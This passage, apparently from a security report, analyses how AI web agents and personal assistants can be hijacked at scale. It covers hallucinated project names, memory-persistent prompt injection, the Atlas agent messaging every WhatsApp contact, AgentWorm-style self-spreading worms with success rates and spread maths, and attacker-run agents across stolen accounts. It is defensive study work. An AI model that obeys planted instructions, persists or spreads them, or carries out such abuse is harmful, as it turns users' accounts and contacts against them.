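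Many of the wrong answers would be useless to an attacker because they contained a placeholder or the name of an existing owner. The better measure of what an attacker could gain is the share of answers that gave an owner's name anyone could register, which was 27% for recent projects.

The abstract also gives a rate of up to 100% for installing add-ons, which the researchers tested mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Users can ask for these add-ons, called skills, by name, and OpenClaw fetches them from a marketplace called ClawHub. In 140 attempts with 14 skills, OpenClaw chose an unregistered name 127 times. The mistakes were also consistent across models, so many agents can fail in the same way before any of them has read hostile text. When the researchers asked for the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, 38 of 40 attempts on four models produced the same unregistered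 name.

To test the complete attack, the researchers put harmless copies online under some of the invented names and tried hostile versions on their own machines. Six coding assistants fetched the project and followed its instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts, depending on the assistant and the attack. OpenClaw and two related assistants did so in 40% to 100% of attempts.

The botnet in the paper's title, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, is a projection from these results, and the researchers did not build one. They reason that many people request popular projects, that models often invent the same wrong name, and that assistants then often follow the instructions they find. The tests support the last two claims. For the first, the researchers rely on public signs of popularity, such as the skill's 212,000 installs, which don't measure how many people would make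 a vulnerable request while the attacker held the name.

The study used harmless copies, so it didn't test GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks. ClawHub told the researchers that its automated reviews and scans block malicious releases. The researchers cited other work that had bypassed such scans and found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

Turning a computer into part of a botnet also requires a terminal, through which software can run commands on the machine. Coding assistants have one, but an agent confined to a browser does not. Invented addresses could still be a problem for web agents. If a user asks for a small shop by name, a web agent might write the shop's address from memory, and an attacker might own the address it writes. The agent would then read a hostile page while it had access to the user's sessions. Spira and colleagues expect the problem to extend to sites such as Amazon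 and eBay, but they tested only GitHub and ClawHub.

Searching the web first prevents most of these mistakes. In tests of the assistant Cursor CLI, 93.4% of addresses were correct after a web search, compared with 0.9% without one. Whether the assistant searched depended partly on the wording of the request. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never searched when told to clone one particular project, but it searched in 80% of attempts when asked to print the command for cloning it. Two users of the same product who want the same thing could therefore face quite different risks.

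An agent that searches for skills also depends on what the search returns. For three ClawHub skills documented in Chinese, an English request did not return the correct skill in the first ten results. An attacker could publish a skill with an English description to appear in its place.

Few of the companies that replied to the researchers treated the problem as theirs to fix. GitHub regarded registering an available name as normal use of its site. Anthropic said that its security programme excluded invented names and that other companies made the applications. OpenClaw considered a skill trusted once the user had installed it. Google filed a bug with its product team, and ClawHub was considering whether to reserve risky names. A provider whose agents invent web addresses probably can't count on anyone else to correct them.

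### Extensions and hosted browsers

All copies of an agent's browser extension come from one publisher and normally update themselves. An attacker who gained control of those updates could change the agent for every user without planting anything on a web page or getting a model to follow malicious instructions. This would be far harder to start than an attack through a hostile comment, but it could affect almost everyone who received the update.

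Other extensions in the same browser are a separate risk. If an extension installed for discount codes or spelling can send commands to the agent, the extension's maker can use the agent's access. Unit 42 has reported a vulnerability in Chrome that allowed extensions to hijack the browser's Gemini panel. To exploit such a flaw against many people, an attacker would have to either get them to install a hostile extension or take over one they already had.

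Hosted browsers, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, store many users' sessions on the provider's machines. An attacker who broke into that storage could enter the users' accounts directly, without hijacking any agents, and might leave no trace on the users' own devices. The number of accounts at risk would depend on how well the provider separates each user's sessions from the others.

The attacks on Operator in *Mind the Web* reached the agent through a web page, not through a break-in to OpenAI's machines. The paper also shows that hosting can reduce risk if the browser saves nothing. Of its nine types of attack, only four apply to a remote agent with no stored sessions and no access to the user's files: stopping the task, trapping the agent in a loop, sending it to the wrong site and making it return false information. However, such an agent can't do much in its user's accounts.

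### What researchers have found on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first looked for phrases common in known attacks, then used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the early matches came from harmless material, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection.

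The genuine cases included pranks, promotional text and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number were attempts to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged that individual site owners had written most of them as experiments or jokes, and it found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

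Cases in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

The archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, where strangers can reach large audiences. The search could also miss attacks that avoid the usual phrases, as many in *Mind the Web* did by posing as help with the task. A count of pages also doesn't measure how many agents visited them, and one hostile comment on a busy site might matter more than hostile text on a thousand abandoned blogs.

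Unit 42 gave a more alarming account in March 2026. Drawing on data from its company's security products, it concluded that attackers were already actively using indirect prompt injection. In several of the 12 cases it detailed, attackers tried to make an agent spend money by buying running shoes, making a donation, subscribing to a paid plan or sending $5,000 to a PayPal account. The text about the $5,000 payment appeared on two sites.

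Google's and Unit 42's findings are more alike than their conclusions. The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). One site owner wanted AI visitors to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Google gave more weight to how crude the attempts were, while Unit 42 focused more on what they would do if they worked. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Google offers agents to the public and Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells protection against attacks on them.

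There is some evidence that the attempts are organised. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tools, but neither it nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Some of the repetition could also come from site owners copying text from one another.

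A search for hostile pages can easily miss coordinated abuse, because one page may be enough to cause it. The kettle listing in Marlow's threat model would count as one case in such a search, whether it had hijacked four agents or 400.

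## Attacks that persist and spread from one account to the next

A malicious product listing can hijack only the agents that open it, and each hijack normally ends with the task. To build a lasting network of hijacked agents, an attacker also needs an instruction that persists after the task in which the agent first read it, a way to make the agent pass it on to other people's agents, and a way to send new orders. Researchers have shown all three in laboratory tests of personal assistants, but the evidence for web agents is less complete.

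| What the attacker needs | Web agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction outlasts the task | Shown in ChatGPT's memory, which researchers reached through the Atlas browser | Shown in coding and personal assistants |
| The agent passes it on | Half shown: Atlas messaged all of one user's contacts, but the reports describe no second hijacked agent | Shown only in laboratories, in chains of up to five steps |
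| The attacker sends new orders | One security company reports remote control of a user's machine | Shown in a laboratory |

### Instructions that outlast the task

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The software around the model gives an agent memory by saving notes, such as the user's shoe size, and adding them to the model's input later. If a hostile page gets the agent to save an instruction as a note, that instruction can reappear in the model's input days after the page has gone.

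In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of such an attack. They built 486 cases around shopping, travel and finance, and ran them with five models on an agent similar to OpenClaw. In each case they gave the agent a hostile request, ended the conversation and deleted its history, keeping only what the agent had saved. Then they started a new conversation with an innocent request.

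On average, the agent saved the hostile material in 77% of attempts. The material returned to the model's input in 86% of those cases and changed the result in 65% of the cases where it returned. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. Notes that the software loads every time always returned, while notes the agent had to search for returned about half the time.

Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. A provider that searches saved notes only for commands would therefore miss the most successful kind of attack. Four widely used injection filters flagged at most 14.8% of the hostile requests on arrival, and at most 36.2% when the saved text reappeared.

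These rates come from a laboratory assistant that received the hostile text as a request, so they may not hold for a web agent that reads it on a page. But researchers have found similar weaknesses in products. Underhill (2025), in *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, reported that the security company LayerX could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through Atlas. Radware, another security company, found a flaw called ZombieAgent that let attackers use ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services to keep access to a user's data. According to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. The entry also describes data theft as having already occurred, but its summary is AI-generated, so this needs confirmation.

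*MemVenom* (2026) extends this research to web agents that save screenshots as well as text. Against these agents, an attacker has to plant a memory that the agent recalls when it sees a relevant page and that changes what the agent clicks or types.

An instruction planted in an agent's memory may survive ordinary use. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested whether planted memories still worked after a series of harmless interactions, and found no general decline across agents that included Claude Code. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because the hostile text can end up in other entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026) counts retrievals of the original entry separately from retrievals of other entries that contain the same text, so that a tester can see which is occurring.

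*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that private memory limits the scale of an attack, whereas a shared store, a synchronised profile or a single summariser for the whole fleet can make many agents fail together. An attack could reach other accounts through shared memory of the kind Deng and colleagues describe, without any agent sending a message.

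### The Atlas agent that messaged every contact

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented a series of attacks on agentic browsers at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on August 5, 2026. The one closest to a self-spreading attack used Atlas, which OpenAI closed four days later.

According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a post on X, and a planted comment under the post sent the agent to a hostile page. The agent then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and messaged every contact. Zenity had to get past several of Atlas's safeguards to make the attack work. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* and Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* both report that the message invited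 the contacts to sign up for the same newsletter.

The Indian Express calls the attack worm-like. The message spread, but the hijack could spread further only if a contact asked an agent to do the sign-up and the agent obeyed the page while it had access to that contact's WhatsApp. None of the three reports describes this happening. Trail of Bits had not tested the same step on Instagram.

Criminals already use people's contact lists to spread ordinary malware. Trend Micro's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025) describes a program that takes over a victim's WhatsApp account and sends copies of itself to their contacts. Fox News' *WhatsApp Web malware spreads banking trojan automatically* describes another campaign, in which the malware reported its progress to the attackers after every 50 messages. Both programs depend on recipients opening a file,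 which many do because it comes from someone they know. An agent that reads its user's messages and follows links unprompted could remove the need for a person to open anything.

OpenAI received Zenity's report in January 2026. A spokesperson said the company had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the new protections also cover the browser features of the new ChatGPT app. SecurityWeek nevertheless describes the flaws as unpatched and argues that there is no easy patch, because the attack relies on the agent's intended ability to read one site and act on another. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an update could stop this particular attack and leave that ability in place. The reports include no independent test of the update.

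OpenAI also looks for such flaws itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's use of automated attacks, trained by reinforcement learning, to find them before criminals can use them.

Zenity's other published cases each stayed within one person's accounts. In one, Atlas added a new delivery address to an Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, but Amazon's shopping assistant placed the order when Atlas asked it to. In a test of Claude in Chrome, a user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which was malicious. The attack could then copy the inbox, share the user's Google Drive files and take over Slack and X accounts with verification codes from Gmail. Anthropic classified the findings as "informative", a label security programmes commonly use for reports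 that need no immediate action.

Zenity found more than 20 flaws in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and considered Atlas the best protected of these products. Zenity has a commercial interest in such results, and announced $125 million in new funding during the same conference.

### Worms among personal assistants

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Morris II, a 2024 experiment with AI email assistants, introduced a worm made of ordinary text. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the assistants forwarded a poisoned email, but the attack gained no lasting control over them and stopped once they no longer retrieved the text.

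Zhang and colleagues built a worm that gets an OpenClaw assistant to write the attacker's instructions into a configuration file, which the software loads every time it starts. The assistant then carries out the instructions after each restart and passes them on in shared chat channels, where other assistants read them.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, and 63% succeeded. They counted a trial as a success only if the assistant saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and then passed them on in reply to a harmless message. The hijacked assistant could try each target up to three times, with up to eight exchanges per attempt, and the extra attempts and exchanges helped with every model.

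| Model | Success after one attempt | Success after up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. Recommending a malicious skill (an OpenClaw add-on) worked in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for instructions sent directly in a message and 51% for a link to a web page. In each of 90 further trials, the instructions were still in the configuration file after five restarts.

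The researchers followed 90 chains for up to five steps each to see how far the worm could travel. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 steps and those that used links averaged 4.1, because each assistant passed on the same file or page. Chains of direct messages averaged 3.0 steps. The models reworded the instructions as they passed them on, and an order from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a colleague.

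Defences that relied on the model's judgement helped only partly. With four of the models, the strictest written warnings reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. Restricting which commands an assistant could run stopped all the harmful commands, but the assistants still saved the attack's instructions and passed them on almost as often as without the restriction. An operator who checked only for harmful commands would not have noticed that these assistants were compromised.

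OpenClaw's sandbox, which keeps an assistant's changes in a temporary container and then discards them, reduced the attack success rate to zero. The researchers found 50 configurations on GitHub that people were using or had backed up, and none had the sandbox switched on.

All the assistants in these tests ran on one computer, and a relay stood in for the real chat services. The researchers planted the instructions in the first assistant themselves. They expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly, since other conversation would compete for the assistants' attention and people might notice the strange messages. The sandbox result also does not transfer directly to a web agent confined to a browser, which has no such configuration file and whose closest equivalent is its saved memory.

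A worm may not need every agent to run the same software. When Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs to Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant, 57% of trials succeeded. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) sent one worm across three open-source agent frameworks without adapting it to each. They withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes. The worm completed three steps within each framework and three in a chain that crossed between them.

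After the first message, the worm needed no human action to spread. The agents regularly checked a file of pending tasks, and the worm wrote itself into that file, so the next scheduled check set it off again. Zha and Wang estimate that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if the intervals between checks were short. An agent with few permissions could also pass the worm's instructions to one that could run any code, which then carried them out with its own broader permissions. The attack succeeded every time with both models they report, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they left a broader comparison to later work.

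Zha and Wang also changed one framework's permissions. Removing permission to send messages stopped only the worm's spread, and removing permission to write files stopped only its persistence. Removing both stopped the worm, but also stopped the agent from doing its ordinary work.

Their own defence, RTW-A, tracks where saved text came from instead. This kind of attack requires the agent to save untrusted text, later read it back, and then do something risky, such as sending a message. RTW-A prevents an agent from reading back untrusted text while it still has risky powers, and removes those powers after the agent reads untrusted material from outside. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated on the framework where they tried it. They also prove that no worm can complete the sequence, provided that the software checks every such read and never loses track of untrusted text. A web agent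 would have difficulty meeting those two conditions because almost everything it reads comes from outside.

### Sending new orders

A worm with fixed instructions can do only what its maker planned. One version of AgentWorm instead has the assistant fetch its instructions from the attacker's web address at every restart. The attacker can change them there without hijacking any assistant again, so assistants that collected data one week could post reviews the next. This version succeeded in 57% of trials, slightly less often than the versions with fixed instructions. The botnet that Spira and colleagues projected from invented names would need a similar channel.

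Zenity (2026) reports that its attacks on web agents included persistence and remote control of a victim's machine. Coordinated abuse requires many hijacked agents to receive orders from the same attacker. An attacker could do this by planting an instruction in each agent's memory to return to a page that the attacker edits. The published accounts of the Atlas and ZombieAgent memory flaws concern individual users, so they don't show how well this would work across a fleet of agents.

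Attackers have already used delayed instructions outside the laboratory. Zenity found a campaign in which attackers copied legitimate skills for AI agents, let the copies build up a clean record, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys from developers' machines. If installed copies updated themselves, agents that had accepted a harmless skill would have received the malicious instructions. The affected family of skills had well over a million installs before Vercel and GitHub removed the listings, but that figure doesn't show how many agents received the later instructions or followed them.

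### The reproduction number

Whether an attack spreads widely or dies out depends on its reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one hijacked agent causes to be hijacked. Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases. For an attack that travels by message:

reproduction number = contacts messaged × share whose agent reads the message × attack success rate

Suppose a hijacked agent messages 100 contacts, and only 5% of them have an agent that reads their messages. If the attack succeeds against 10% of those agents, the reproduction number is 100 × 5% × 10% = 0.5. One starting case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, then an eighth. The outbreak dies out after hijacking an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, including the first.

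Now suppose agents become more popular and read the message for 30% of contacts. The reproduction number is 100 × 30% × 10% = 3, although the model is no easier to hijack than before. One case leads to 3, then 9, then 27, and after five rounds the total is 364. If the provider limits each agent to 10 recipients, the reproduction number falls to 10 × 30% × 10% = 0.3. In this example, any limit of 33 recipients or fewer would keep it below 1.

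Even if each hijacked agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the spread still matters when an attack starts in many places at once. If a hostile comment hijacks 400 agents and each leads, directly or indirectly, to one more on average, the attacker ends up with about 800.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula but leave out the middle term. They assume that each assistant contacts five others in every round and that all five read the message, which gives 5 × 84% = 4.2 for the most vulnerable model and 2.0 for the most resistant. From these figures they project that a worm would level off at 95% or more of 40,000 assistants if owners cleaned 5% of the hijacked ones each round, and at 37% to 58% even if owners cleaned half. The assumption that every recipient reads the message is plausible for assistants that share a busy channel, but far less so for people's private contacts.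 If only 5% of recipients' assistants read the message, 4.2 falls to 0.21.

The simple formula treats every user as average, but real contact lists vary. Colleagues at a company that has given everyone the same agent might read 60% of each other's messages through it. With 100 contacts and a 10% success rate, each compromised account inside that company would compromise 6 others on average, even if the average across the fleet were 0.5.

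An attack also spreads further when some users have many more contacts than others, even if the average is the same. Suppose half of users have 20 contacts and half have 180, which keeps the average at 100. If contacts are mutual, someone with 180 appears in nine times as many lists as someone with 20, and receives nine times as many of the attacker's messages. The average recipient therefore has 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 20 = 164 contacts. After the first round, the reproduction number is 164 × 5% × 10% = 0.82 instead of 0.5, and the expected total for each starting case rises from 2 to nearly 4.

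The formula also assumes that each message reaches a new agent. This is reasonable at first, but friends share many of the same contacts, so later messages increasingly go to agents that the attacker has already hijacked or that have already resisted. Growth then slows, and a projection that keeps multiplying by 3 will soon be too high.

The attack success rate can also change as an attack spreads from one agent to the next. In AgentWorm's chains of direct messages, it fell as the models reworded the instructions, but repeated attempts raised it. Tests that allow three attempts may therefore overstate the danger of a single WhatsApp message. Tests that use messages from strangers could understate it if agents or their users trust friends more.

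"Contacts messaged" has to include everyone an agent messages while it is hijacked. A limit of 10 recipients per day reduces the example's reproduction number to 0.3 only if the hijack ends within a day. If the instruction stays in the agent's memory and the agent messages 10 new people every day, it reaches all 100 contacts after ten days, and the reproduction number is 3 again.

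## Attackers who run their own agents across stolen and fake accounts

Attackers can run their own agents instead of hijacking someone else's. They first steal logins or register new accounts, then direct the agents to use them.

### Getting the accounts and the agents

A stolen session cookie often works in the attacker's own browser. Stolen passwords are less convenient, because the site may require a second factor or detect the unfamiliar device. An attacker can register new accounts without a victim, but these accounts have no history, and the attacker may have to pass an email or identity check.

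The attacker also needs software to operate the accounts. They can subscribe to a commercial web agent, but the provider can see their requests and close their account with the service. Or they can run an openly available model on their own machines, where no provider can do either.

An attacker who steals a user's account with an agent provider can gain both an agent and access to the user's connected accounts. Marlow users have each connected four accounts on average, so an attacker who took over 1,000 Marlow accounts might be able to act in about 4,000 others. The attacker would need no further passwords for accounts where Marlow still held active sessions.

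Criminals already buy and sell accounts at AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that offered cheap access to Claude, stole its customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. The resellers wanted access to the model, and Anthropic does not report that anyone used the logins to act in the victims' accounts on other sites.

### How the two kinds of attack differ

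| | Hijacked agents | Attacker-run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Sessions that users have opened for their own agents | Stolen passwords and cookies, or newly registered accounts |
| Cost | Mostly fixed, since one hostile page can reach many agents and someone else pays for the model | Grows with the number of accounts, connections and model requests |
| Network origin | The user's own connection, or the provider's machines if the browser is hosted | Rented home connections, hacked systems, or a provider's machines if the attacker uses a hosted agent |
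| Trace at the website | Established accounts that each do something out of character | New accounts with little history, old sessions on new devices, or many accounts that behave alike |
| Who can stop it | The provider, for its whole fleet at once, or the site that carries the hostile content | The website, or the provider if the attacker uses its product |

The seller in Marlow's threat model needed only one product listing to hijack 400 agents, and each extra review cost nothing. To post 300 reviews with their own agents, the seller would need about 300 accounts. If each account cost €2 to buy and €1 to operate, the total would be €900, and twice as many reviews would cost twice as much. But the seller could choose when each review appeared instead of waiting for shoppers' agents to open the listing.

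Attackers can lower that cost by stealing API keys, the codes that identify which customer to bill for using a paid model. Anthropic found a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The provider's records attribute such activity to the key's rightful owner, so blocking it can also interrupt the owner's service.

Marlow would also lose its best warning sign, a mismatch between what a user requested and what the agent did. An attacker with a Marlow account requests the review, so the agent's actions match the request.

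The remaining signs come mostly from comparing accounts and devices. SOCRadar, a security company, suggests looking for imported sessions, contradictions between a browser's network and device details, and identical automation patterns on supposedly separate devices. Using a VPN, which hides a visitor's network address, is much weaker evidence. According to CIO Influence's *Fingerprint Report*, the device-identification company Fingerprint detected a VPN in roughly one in five of its checks across all traffic.

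Nearly all the documented criminal and state-backed cases below belong on the attacker-run side of the table. The hijacking of web agents in people's logged-in accounts is so far known mainly from researchers' demonstrations. However, several of the criminal and state-backed cases involve general AI tools or simple bots, and only some show software acting inside other people's accounts.

### The account factory of GTG-50020

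Anthropic's threat report, published on September 10, 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, is Russian-speaking and financially motivated. It had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one case, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

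GTG-50020 also ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Bots registered accounts at exchanges and marketplaces from browser profiles disguised as separate devices, and got past the sign-up and identity checks. This gave the actor a stock of verified accounts for later operations. In a related scheme, the actor directed victims to a lookalike site that relayed a genuine identity check. When the victims verified themselves, the actor captured the resulting session.

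Anthropic does not report how many accounts the factory opened or what the actor later did with them. It refers to "bots", which could mean fixed scripts or agents that chose their own clicks. The case is good evidence that someone automated the whole process of opening verified accounts, but it does not establish that they used web agents.

The same actor also used prompt injection to steal API keys. It planted instructions in an AI company's automated system for testing models, which then disclosed the keys it held. The actor used them to continue its attacks. A later campaign from the same infrastructure tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never obtained. The prompt injection hijacked a company's testing system, not a consumer's web agent.

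Anthropic's investigators found these operations because the actors used Claude. That gave the company evidence the exchanges and marketplaces did not have, since each could see only the accounts opened on its own site.

### Other people's sessions in Anthropic's cases

Two other cases in the report come closer to software acting in many people's accounts. GTG-20006, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with a Russian state espionage group, used browsers without a visible window to link itself to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an extra device, then copied their conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. The actor had automated much of its wider operation with AI, but this part relied partly on an existing open-source library for controlling WhatsApp.

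In the second case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all of their operation. They broke into an online software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's business sign-in service from over 40 organisations.

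Those tokens came from a store of sessions, much like those that hosted browser providers keep, so the attackers did not have to trick each user separately. The victims were business customers. The number of token sets is not the number of accounts the attackers entered.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using Claude's answers to improve Alibaba's models. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to them between May and July 2026. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic described as fraudulent, or about 850 per account. These accounts requested answers and did not act on websites, but the allegation suggests how many fake customers an AI provider might have before it removes them.

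### Google's six-hour case

On September 8, 2026, Google's threat researchers published an account of an attack that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the attack to someone who probably wanted money.

The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. They then built a group of cooperating agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, harvested credentials, corrected their own errors and changed network addresses with almost no human help. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* states that the six hours included planning, building and running the campaign, but not the original break-in.

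Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* adds that the agents ran on stolen infrastructure. An attack launched from a company's cloud systems can appear to come from that company, so a website that blocks the addresses it came from may also block the company's legitimate traffic.

Google's case shows how quickly agents can collect account credentials, but the published details do not describe agents logging in and acting as the owners. The "thousands of credentials" also may not belong to thousands of people. Another framework in the same research managed more than 23,800 stolen credentials, including API keys for cloud and AI services, according to IT-Administrator.

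IT-Administrator also reports that attackers used malware called DUSTMAKER, which gets AI coding assistants to run commands in the background through prompt injection. Like GTG-50020's attack on the testing system, this hijacking happened outside the laboratory, though it targeted programmers' tools.

On November 16, Google published another edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. The September research gave a more cautious account of how far this had gone. Financial Express notes that people were still involved in the attacks and many of the AI techniques were still being tested.

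### Browsers that disguise one operator as many

A website can often recognise a returning device without a cookie by its fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. If 200 accounts share one fingerprint, that suggests a single operator. An antidetect browser gives each account a separate profile with its own fingerprint, so the accounts seem to belong to unrelated people.

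Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, published a study of these browsers on October 20, 2026. The study focused on AdsPower, Multilogin and Kameleo because criminals mentioned them in underground forums and marketplaces. All three have legitimate users, such as marketing agencies that manage accounts for several clients.

TechRadar's *AI 'antidetect' browsers are making scams, fraud, and influence operations harder to spot* reports that the researchers found criminals in those discussions mainly used the browsers to operate accounts with stolen session cookies, most often bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals also tested stolen payment cards, applied for loans under invented identities and created fake accounts in bulk. Some kept the fake accounts active for a while before using them, to make them look more credible.

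AdsPower lets language models control its browser profiles through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to operate other software. Its marketplace also has templates for liking, commenting and sending messages from many accounts. Before such automation, operators had to keep configuring profiles and producing content by hand, according to Infobae's *Expertos alertan que la IA facilita el fraude online mediante navegadores antidetección* (2026).

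Check Point concludes that these connections "remove the human operator from the execution layer", but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The product features show that a model can control many disguised profiles, and the forum posts show that criminals use the browsers. Neither shows how many accounts models are operating now.

The study also compared devices, networks, sessions, behaviour and published content. It found that coordinated activity was hard to detect when a security system examined each account alone.

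### Tests of whether agents refuse

A provider's model might not refuse to take part in these attacks. In early 2025, Push Security, which sells browser security, gave login details and a list of business applications to Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. Operator attempted to log in to the applications and take actions inside them. This was a demonstration on one product that no longer exists, and Push Security did not measure a refusal rate.

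In October 2025, hCaptcha, a company that sells protection against bots, tested five agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, on 20 common forms of abuse. The agents attempted nearly every request, and when they failed, it was usually because they lacked a necessary tool, not because they refused. hCaptcha profits from concern about automated abuse, and its test predates the current models. The test is reasonable evidence that agents rarely refused abusive requests in 2025, but a provider would need to repeat it on its current product.

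In the real attacks described in Anthropic's newer report, actors used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to carry out or direct large parts of their operations, so refusals did not reliably stop them. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. That difference is encouraging, but this was not a controlled test, and the actors may have had other reasons to choose the older models.

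A report on successful misuse also leaves out people who gave up after a refusal. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic did not publish overall figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside the company can calculate how often refusals work.

Coordinated abuse is hard for even a careful model to detect, because many of the individual requests are ordinary. Honest users also ask agents to sign in with a password, post a five-star review or message a seller. Nothing in one such request shows that the same person has sent it from 300 accounts, so the provider can find out only by comparing accounts.

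### What agents add to ordinary bots

Criminals already use bots to try stolen passwords in bulk, an attack called credential stuffing. A script can send a username and password to a login form without interpreting the page. A web agent has to run a model at each step, which makes it slower and more expensive for the same job.

Suppose an attacker has one million stolen email and password pairs, of which 0.5% work at a particular shop. If an agent costs €0.05 per login, trying them all would cost €50,000. A script could find the 5,000 working pairs for far less, and the attacker could then send agents into only those accounts for €250. Making the login page harder for scripts to use would raise the cost of finding the working pairs, but would do little about cookies that let the attacker skip the login.

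Agents are more useful once the attacker is inside an account. A script that downloads invoices from one service may fail on the next, or after a redesign, while an agent can read the new page and look for the right button. Push Security made this argument in 2025 about business applications, whose varied login pages had limited what one script could attack. An agent can also write a different message to each of an account's contacts, or pick out the emails worth stealing.

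Much of the activity in the documented cases still relied on older tools. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran an existing scanner on ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for exposed credentials. Ordinary automation was also a large problem before agents became common. CIO Influence reports that Fingerprint linked 96% of the desktop automation it detected in 2025 to abuse, though Fingerprint sells bot detection and the figure covers only the automation its product recognised.

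The best-supported benefit of agents to attackers is therefore that they save labour. In Google's case, agents fixed their own errors, which a person would otherwise have had to do. Anthropic judges that several of the campaigns it reported would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. Neither company compares an agent-run campaign with a similar scripted one, so the evidence does not yet show how many more accounts one criminal can manage by using agents.

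## Testing the agents and estimating how many accounts an attack would reach

It is hard to tell from the attacks documented so far how many accounts one hostile page could reach through a fleet of agents. A provider can estimate this from usage records and tests of its own agents, but it has to be careful about what each number measures.

### The loss estimate

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

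accounts harmed = users × share exposed × attack success rate × share of hijacks that complete the harmful action

The share exposed is the share of users whose agents read the hostile content before someone removes it. Suppose 0.5% of Marlow's one million users have an agent that reads a hostile comment, and 60% of hijacked agents complete the attacker's task. The comment reaches 5,000 agents. At an attack success rate of 1%, it hijacks 50 agents and harms 30 accounts, while at 80% it hijacks 4,000 agents and harms 2,400 accounts.

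Marlow can estimate how many accounts an attack would reach by counting how many users' agents open each page where outsiders can write. The pages opened by the most agents matter most, because an attacker would choose them, but agents may still miss a post on a busy site. When *MUZZLE* tested attacks on a copy of a discussion forum, new posts moved down the feed so quickly that the agent never saw them.

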